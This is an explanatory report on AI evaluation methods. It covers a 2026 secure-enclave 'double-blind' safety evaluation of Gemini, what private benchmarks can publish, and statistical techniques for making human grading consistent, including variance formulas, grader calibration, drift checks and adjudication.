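On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way to test an AI model while keeping both the model and the test questions secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot with four other organisations. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model from 2025. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The nonprofit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides.

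The model ran on the prompts inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's operator shouldn't be able to read. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The processor also uses secret numbers from the factory to sign a hash of the enclave's software. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. The manufacturer vouches for the signature, so people elsewhere can check that a genuine chip is running exactly the program they agreed to.

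*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes in both balances, outputs who has more and deletes everything. Each checks the signed hash before sending their balance. Neither has to trust the other, because the program can't reveal anything else.

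Testing a model takes more steps, since each side also has code to protect. For Google and AVERI, the intended procedure is as follows:

1. Google gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, and AVERI gathers its prompts and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side asks for the signed hash and compares it with the software it expects.
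4. If necessary, Google supplies a dummy model so that AVERI can try out its code.
5. Both sides send their material through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret passages, but software checks that those passages use only approved operations, such as arithmetic, which can't send data out.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave puts the prompts to the model and releases the results to whichever side they have agreed on.

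AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff graded them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

### What the pilot achieved

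Trask and colleagues report that the test ran successfully on a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. They say this kind of enclave adds less than 5% in computing overhead. They don't report how Gemini scored or how many prompts AVERI used, so their paper provides evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety.

The 2026 pilot went well beyond a 2024 trial of the same approach because both sides now had secrets to protect. In the trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five items from a public biology dataset.

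But Google and AVERI couldn't fully carry out step 6. Gemini depends on unpublished Google code, and replacing it with open components would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code that handled its prompts, and that the software couldn't restrict all of that code to approved operations. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its published source, which would be the surest way to confirm what the hash stands for. And the evaluators relied on a Google service to sign and verify the report on what the enclave was running.

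These gaps are more serious because the enclave was on Google's own cloud. An enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against them. The provider normally has little interest in its customers' data, but in this case it belonged to the company that wasn't supposed to see the prompts. The announcement's statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore too strong. Google would probably have had to cheat to see them, though, and the arrangement gives good protection against the more likely problem of prompts accidentally ending up in a log and later in training data. Using another company's cloud would reduce the remaining risk.

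An evaluator also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. The weights are secret, so AVERI can't check this by inspecting them. It could instead put the same harmless questions to the enclave and the public service and compare the answers.

Larger models will need many chips working together, which Trask and colleagues plan to try next. They consider computing cost a smaller obstacle than the legal agreements and code reviews that each test requires. For an ordinary benchmark, a contract that forbids the developer from storing prompts may be enough. Google says such contracts have long kept outside prompts confidential, but an evaluator can't verify this directly.

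### Whether "double-blind" is the right name

In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the real drug, so their expectations can't affect the results. Google and its partners use "double-blind" to mean that two organisations hide their property from each other, which doesn't stop graders' expectations from affecting their verdicts. AVERI's staff were testing one model and knew which it was, and Trask and colleagues don't mention mixing in answers from people or other models.

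Readers who take the pilot's name literally may think the pilot had a protection against bias that it lacked. "Mutually confidential" would be more accurate. First Proof's referees were closer to blind in the medical sense, because they knew each submission only by an animal name.

The pilot was first only in combining one organisation's unpublished benchmark with another's proprietary general-purpose model. Trask and colleagues mention that MedPerf, an MLCommons project for testing medical AI on private data, had already evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in Google's enclaves.

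### What an enclave can't do for human grading

An enclave protects prompts and answers only until a person has to read them. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, AILuminate normally avoids human review by using specialised AI models to decide which responses are acceptable. Such models could run inside the enclave, and the signed hash would show exactly which ones had graded the answers. Human graders need a readable copy, so each of them could leak it. A benchmark like GDPval needs graders from all 44 occupations it covers.

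An enclave could sign the verdicts to show that nobody altered them afterwards, but no chip can certify that a grader was competent or careful. The signature would look the same whether the grader spent two hours on a verdict or two minutes.

Hiding the answers from the developer also prevents it from helping to find the benchmark's faults. OpenAI found many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified by studying tasks that its own model kept failing. Google can't do that with AVERI's prompts because it doesn't know which ones Gemini failed or what the model wrote, so it can't notice if an AVERI grader misreads an answer. The evaluator can partly compensate by having a second group regrade a random sample and publishing how often the two groups disagreed.

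Running a benchmark in an enclave doesn't fix poor tasks or poor grading, so outsiders still need evidence about both. For example, the pylint task that required a function named `get_annotation` would reject correct code inside an enclave too, and the signed record would prove only that the faulty test had run as agreed.

### What a private benchmark can publish

Most benchmark makers can afford to release some sample tasks. MLCommons published 1,200 prompts for AILuminate, which has more than 24,000 in total. Samples are most informative if the makers choose them at random, because hand-picked examples are likely to be better than the rest. Suppose that readers check every task in a random sample and find no faults. The share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark could still plausibly be as high as this:

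| Tasks checked, with no faults found | Highest plausible share of faulty tasks (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

Even a small published sample can reveal that a benchmark is very faulty. Errors affected 42% of FrontierMath's original problems, so a random sample of 12 would have had a more than 99% chance of including at least one faulty problem. Readers would still have had to spot the error, and a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. Benchmark makers should leave published tasks out of the main score, as Epoch does.

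General instructions for graders reveal little about the tasks, so the makers can publish them in full. They should explain what counts as a pass, how graders should treat ties, and whether graders know which work came from an AI. Rubrics for individual tasks would reveal too much, but the makers can publish those for the sample tasks.

Benchmark makers can also release every grade, with code numbers in place of the tasks' and graders' names. Outsiders could then calculate chance-corrected agreement and look for graders who consistently favour one company's models. The Remote Labor Index, for example, could have published how often individual graders accepted a piece of work without revealing anything about the projects.

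An error audit should report who checked the tasks, how many they read, what they found and how the scores changed. Epoch disclosed the 42% and rescored a selection of older models on the corrected problems. An audit by outsiders under a confidentiality agreement would be more convincing than one by the benchmark's makers. The contract with any sponsor therefore has to let the makers admit auditors without the sponsor's permission.

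The makers can also publish a hash of the complete task set before they test any models. When they retire the benchmark and release the tasks, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody changed a task after seeing the scores. FrontierMath's hardest tier would be a good candidate for release, since the leading models have solved nearly all of it.

Without revealing anything about the tasks, the makers can and should disclose who paid, who owns the tasks, which companies can see them, and how many versions of a model each company tried before it published a score. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous answers, and published only the strongest result. For FrontierMath, a one-sentence disclosure on 20 December 2024 would have let readers know that the company announcing a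 record score already had the answers.

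## Making human grades consistent and precise enough

A benchmark's score can depend on who the graders are, even when its tasks are sound and its owner is honest. Collecting more grades removes only some of this uncertainty, so benchmark makers need to know where it comes from before they decide what to pay for.

### Three sources of chance variation

Suppose a grader gives a model's work 1 if it beats the expert's and 0 if it doesn't, and the benchmark reports the average. Chance affects that average in three ways. Other tasks might have suited the model better, another attempt at the same task might have gone worse, and another grader might have disagreed. If these effects are independent, the variance of the average is:

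V = T/n + A/(n × a) + G/(n × a × g)

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *a* the number of attempts per task and *g* the number of graders per attempt. T is the variance between tasks, A the variance between attempts at the same task, and G the variance between graders of the same attempt. The square root of V is the standard error of the score.

Assume that T is 0.09, A is 0.05 and G is 0.10. Together they make 0.24, which is the variance of a single verdict on a model that wins 40% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). The values are invented but plausible. Differences between tasks make up 64% of T and A combined, and *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found shares from 59% to 95% on a code benchmark. A G of 0.10 means that two graders contradict each other on 20% of attempts, somewhat less often than GDPval's graders did. With GDPval's 220 tasks, three attempts and three graders:

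V = 0.09/220 + 0.05/660 + 0.10/1,980 = 0.000535

standard error = √V = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Graders per attempt | Gradings | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 1 | 1 | 220 | 3.3 |
| 220 | 3 | 3 | 1,980 | 2.3 |
| 220 | 9 | 1 | 1,980 | 2.2 |
| 448 | 1 | 1 | 448 | 2.3 |
| 1,980 | 1 | 1 | 1,980 | 1.1 |

Grading each of the 220 tasks nine times instead of once lowers the standard error by only a point. Even unlimited grading would leave it at 2.0 points, because 220 tasks is a small sample. Grading 1,980 different tasks once each would take the same number of gradings and lower the standard error to 1.1 points.

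But new tasks cost money too. In this example, 448 tasks graded once give the same precision as 220 tasks graded nine times, with 1,532 fewer gradings for each model. At GDPval's $86 per grading, that saves up to $132,000 per model. The savings from the first model would cover the 228 extra tasks only if they cost less than about $580 each. They probably cost more, since an expert needs nearly seven hours just to do a typical GDPval task. If they cost $1,500 each, it would take three models to recover the expense. Expanding from 220 to 1,980 tasks would cost $2.6 million at that price, and in research mathematics there may not be enough suitable problems to buy.

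Evidence from translation supports having more tasks and fewer grades for each. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators and used them to simulate repeated evaluations of the same translation systems. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. But the best split can depend on the measure. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), adding items helped most when the researchers counted wins, while adding ratings per item helped most when they measured average error.

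Extra gradings also help more in a comparison of two models on the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that such comparisons can remove much of the task noise, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. If every task were equally hard for both models in the example, nine gradings per task instead of one would cut the standard error of the difference between their scores from 3.7 points to 1.6.

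### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each grading as independent, so it leaves out any bias that all graders share, such as a preference for long documents. More grading can't remove that shared bias.

A grader can also carry a personal preference from task to task. Suppose each grader leans for or against a model's style, and these leanings have a standard deviation of 10 points. If *k* graders share the work equally, the variance has a fourth part:

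0.10² / k = 0.01/k

With five graders, the 1,980-task benchmark has a standard error of 4.6 points instead of 1.1. With 50 graders, the standard error is 1.8 points. Benchmark makers should therefore divide the grading among many graders and publish how many they used.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this effect with AI judges that scored chatbot answers from 0 to 5. On one test, a single judge needed 153 questions to be as reliable as two judges with 30. The effect nearly disappeared when the judges compared answers in pairs instead. Human graders may have weaker or less steady preferences than AI judges, so these numbers don't apply directly to them.

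The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for groups of related questions.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how often expert panels agree. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, but only half of the papers accepted by one were also accepted by the other.

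The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with more papers, as *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes. They duplicated a random tenth of the submissions and split the reviewers at random between the two copies. The committees, which usually had at least three reviewers and a chair, didn't know about the duplicates. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, 203 (23.0%) got one acceptance and one rejection. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Together, these rates give a kappa of about 0.34, slightly below the estimate for GDPval's individual graders, even though each decision came from a whole committee.

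The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentation, with only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. A benchmark could have the same problem if it asks graders which work is outstanding instead of which is acceptable.

Many of the split decisions concerned borderline papers. The share of splits drops from 23.0% to 16.0% if papers that one committee had marked as close to the line are counted as matches. The organisers later showed the committees' chairs each other's reviews. In 48% of the responses, the chairs said the paper could have gone either way, in 45% that they stood by their decision, and in 7% that the other committee was right. The organisers had feedback on fewer than half of the split decisions, and the chairs who replied may have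 been unusually sure of their judgement.

Some of the disagreement may come from the experiment itself, because some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more likely to accept them. Conference reviewers also judge novelty and importance, and people disagree more about those than about whether a proof is correct. First Proof's referees had a narrower question and agreed far more often.

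Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 scores from 2014 to split the reviewers' ratings into three parts:

| Part of the score | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quality on which reviewers agree | 1.28 | 46% |
| A reviewer's general harshness or leniency | 0.24 | 9% |
| A reviewer's own opinion of the particular paper | 1.27 | 46% |

If reviewers' opinions were independent, averaging three of them would cut the variance from those opinions to a third. Two committees' average scores, corrected for harshness, would then have a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The measured correlation was only 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influence one another, so their errors don't cancel out.

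Benchmark makers who already have several grades for each piece of work may be able to estimate by simulation how much a second panel would change the results, without grading everything twice. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees from ordinary conference reviews. With three reviewers each, the simulated committees disagreed about as often as the real committees of 2021.

### Training and qualifying tests

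Before clinic managers grade staff schedules, they could practise on a few and discuss the difficult ones. For example, a schedule might be legal but leave a single nurse on duty on Sunday night. Unless the managers agree in advance how serious this is, the grade will depend on who gives it.

Medical schools have long trained the doctors who examine students' clinical skills, with mixed results. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*. Some found modest gains in consistency or accuracy, while in others training changed little or only made examiners stricter. The largest controlled trial in the review had 171 examiners from 12 medical schools. As part of the training, examiners watched an excellent and a borderline performance, learned the recommended marks and discussed them. This didn't improve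 accuracy overall, but it did make marks for borderline performances more accurate and the most extreme examiners less extreme.

Smaller studies sometimes report much larger gains. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, which tested a form for rating doctors' teaching, training raised the reliability of the ratings from 0.04 to 0.64. But *"On the same page"?* found no evidence that telling examiners how harsh they had been reduced the differences between them, and the examiners judged their own severity less accurately afterwards.

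A qualifying test can at least keep out people who apply the standard very differently. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large US school test, uses one, according to NCES, the US government's education statistics agency. After training, people who want to mark the longer answers must mark a set with known scores before they can start. The required accuracy depends on the question. Under NCES's guidelines, agreement should be close to 100% for a simple two-point maths question, but 60% is acceptable for a complex piece of writing marked on six levels.

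Qualifying tests select graders who agree with whoever set the known scores. If that person overvalues attractive formatting, the graders who pass may too. For a professional benchmark, several experts should therefore score the qualifying set independently, and the makers should leave out work on which those experts reasonably disagree.

### Checking graders during the work

Graders can pass a test and later become careless or change their standards. To detect this, a benchmark's makers can mix in work of known quality without telling graders which it is. METR did this with human code that had already been merged, and maintainers accepted only 68% of it. A benchmark's makers could also mix in work known to be faulty.

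Known items can reveal changes in grading within a single session. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, medical examiners marked filmed performances placed among live ones. The same films got 6.2% lower scores late in the sequence than early, so the examiners' marking must have changed. If graders see one model's work in the morning and another's in the afternoon, a drift like this could look like a difference in quality. Randomizing the order of the work prevents this.

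Assessing one grader takes many items of known quality. If she accepts 14 of 20 good pieces, her acceptance rate is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Twenty such pieces are enough to identify a very unusual grader, but not one who is slightly too strict.

In the US school test, a second person also routinely marks a random sample of answers, about 5% in large assessments and 25% in smaller ones, and supervisors review about 5% of each marker's work. For AI benchmarks, these checks would be much cheaper than having three people grade every answer, and they would still produce an estimate of agreement between graders.

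### Comparing scores from different months

If a model won 40% of its comparisons in March and a newer one won 44% in September, the newer model may be better, or the September graders may care less about faults common in AI work. Even if the graders are the same people, they may have become more used to AI work. Comparing both models with the same human work removes some differences in harshness but not changes in taste.

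Changing the panel of graders can change results substantially. *Leveraging feedback mechanisms to improve the quality of objective structured clinical examinations* cites a study in which changing the examiners altered up to 16% of pass-or-fail decisions. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that dividing a benchmark into batches with separate graders also added variance and raised the number of ratings needed to tell models apart.

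School testers check whether marking has changed over time by having markers rescore some old answers and comparing the new scores with the originals. In 2020, for example, markers rescored reading answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. A benchmark's September graders could likewise regrade some of the March model's work, mixed in with the new model's.

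The choice of which old work to regrade can affect the results. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022), a report by Donoghue, McClellan and Hess for the testing organisation ETS, shows that the usual statistics can be misleading unless researchers reweight the sample. For example, if the makers regrade only work that got top marks, the average will probably fall even if standards haven't changed, because some of those marks were lucky.

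Detecting a small shift in grading standards requires a lot of regrading. If a new grader reverses 29% of old verdicts by chance, roughly GDPval's rate, then regrading 200 pieces of work can reveal a shift of about 7.5 points. Detecting a two-point shift would require regrading about 2,800. Benchmark maintainers who can't regrade that many shouldn't present a two-point gain since last year as progress.

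Grading drift can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes research in which drift changed students' results by less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points. But Measurement Inc. sells scoring services, so it has an interest in reporting stable scores. The finding also may not apply to a benchmark that hires specialists for a few weeks, because grading large school tests is far more routine.

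### Correcting for harsh and lenient graders

Suppose two lawyers grade memos out of 10. Lawyer A gives model X's memo a 7, and lawyer B gives model Y's memo a 6. Both also grade a third memo, which gets a 6 from A and a 4 from B. If B is always two points harsher, A would have given Y's memo an 8, so Y's memo is better than X's. Without the shared memo, there would be no way to tell whether Y's memo scored lower because it was worse or because B grades more harshly.

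In practice, this correction needs many shared items and a statistical model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use one that works with the odds of getting a given grade instead of the one just below it:

log-odds = quality of the work − difficulty of the criterion − grader's severity − threshold for that grade

The threshold varies by grader because some people avoid the ends of a scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the statistical model to 15 people's ratings of news summaries. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models, but two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of it after the correction. A harsh grader who was reluctant to use extreme scores had rated many of the summaries by the model that then ranked first.

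Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept. They had to fit the correction separately for each source of summaries because a joint model didn't work, so the new ranking is doubtful. Still, the example shows that the order of models can depend on who graded which work.

A simpler solution is to have the same person grade every model's answer to a task. A harsh grader then affects all the models alike. In the translation study, this roughly doubled the stability of the English–German rankings compared with unrestricted assignment. Riley and colleagues also tried subtracting each grader's average score and dividing by the spread of that grader's scores, which helped most when the assignments were badly balanced.

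Correcting for graders' severity can help more in some cases than in others. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in language teaching, severity accounted for 27% to 33% of the variation in practitioners' ratings. In the NeurIPS scores it accounted for only 9%, so a perfect correction would have left most of the disagreement in place.

### Settling disagreements

When two graders disagree, a third can decide. Suppose each grader independently recognises the better of two documents 80% of the time. The first two will both be right in 64% of cases, both wrong in 4% and split in 32%. If a third grader decides the splits, the final verdict is right 89.6% of the time. This is as accurate as having three graders judge every pair and taking the majority, but it takes only 2.3 gradings per pair on average. The third grader never sees the 4% of cases in which both were wrong, so the benchmark's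 makers should also check a sample of unanimous verdicts.

Adjudication can also reduce an error that averaging does not. In the GDPval example, graders who were right 82% of the time made a 33% win rate look like 39%. If a third expert settled disagreements, the win rate would look like about 36%. This assumes that one document really is better and that the graders' mistakes are independent.

Letting graders discuss a case is riskier, because agreement within a group may not extend to other groups. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement among reviewers of medical research proposals with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. Alpha was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, because each panel had reached its own consensus.

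The 2021 NeurIPS data also show little gain in agreement after discussion. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575 when the first reviews came out and 0.586 after authors had responded and reviewers had talked. Discussion can still reveal an error that graders missed. Graders should therefore record their verdicts before they talk, and the benchmark should calculate agreement from those initial verdicts.

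### When experts are entitled to disagree

All these methods can also remove differences that a benchmark ought to keep. *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment* (Edwards, Yeates and colleagues, 2025) describes two views of disagreement between examiners, that at least one of them is mistaken or that experts can legitimately differ. Medical schools usually take the first view in exams that decide whether students pass.

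Cortes and Lawrence warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake, because some variety in judgement keeps one kind of good work from always being rejected. Among papers accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores did not correlate significantly with citations seven years later. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. The reviewers were apparently better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones, though citations are a crude measure of quality.

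Written justifications like GDPval's can help an adjudicator distinguish graders' mistakes from differences in judgment. If a clinic manager overlooked a nurse's 20-hour shift, the adjudicator should correct the manager's verdict. But if two managers disagree only because they weigh overtime and readability differently, forcing them to agree would replace two useful opinions with an arbitrary rule. The benchmark should keep both verdicts and ensure that its graders resemble the people who will use the work.

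A benchmark should also publish how the verdicts split on each task, because an average hides this. One model may win half of its comparisons because managers are evenly divided over every schedule it makes. Another may have the same win rate because all the managers prefer its schedules for small clinics and none prefer them for large ones. A small clinic could conclude from the split verdicts that its own manager would probably be satisfied with the second model's schedules, but it couldn't conclude this about the first model's.
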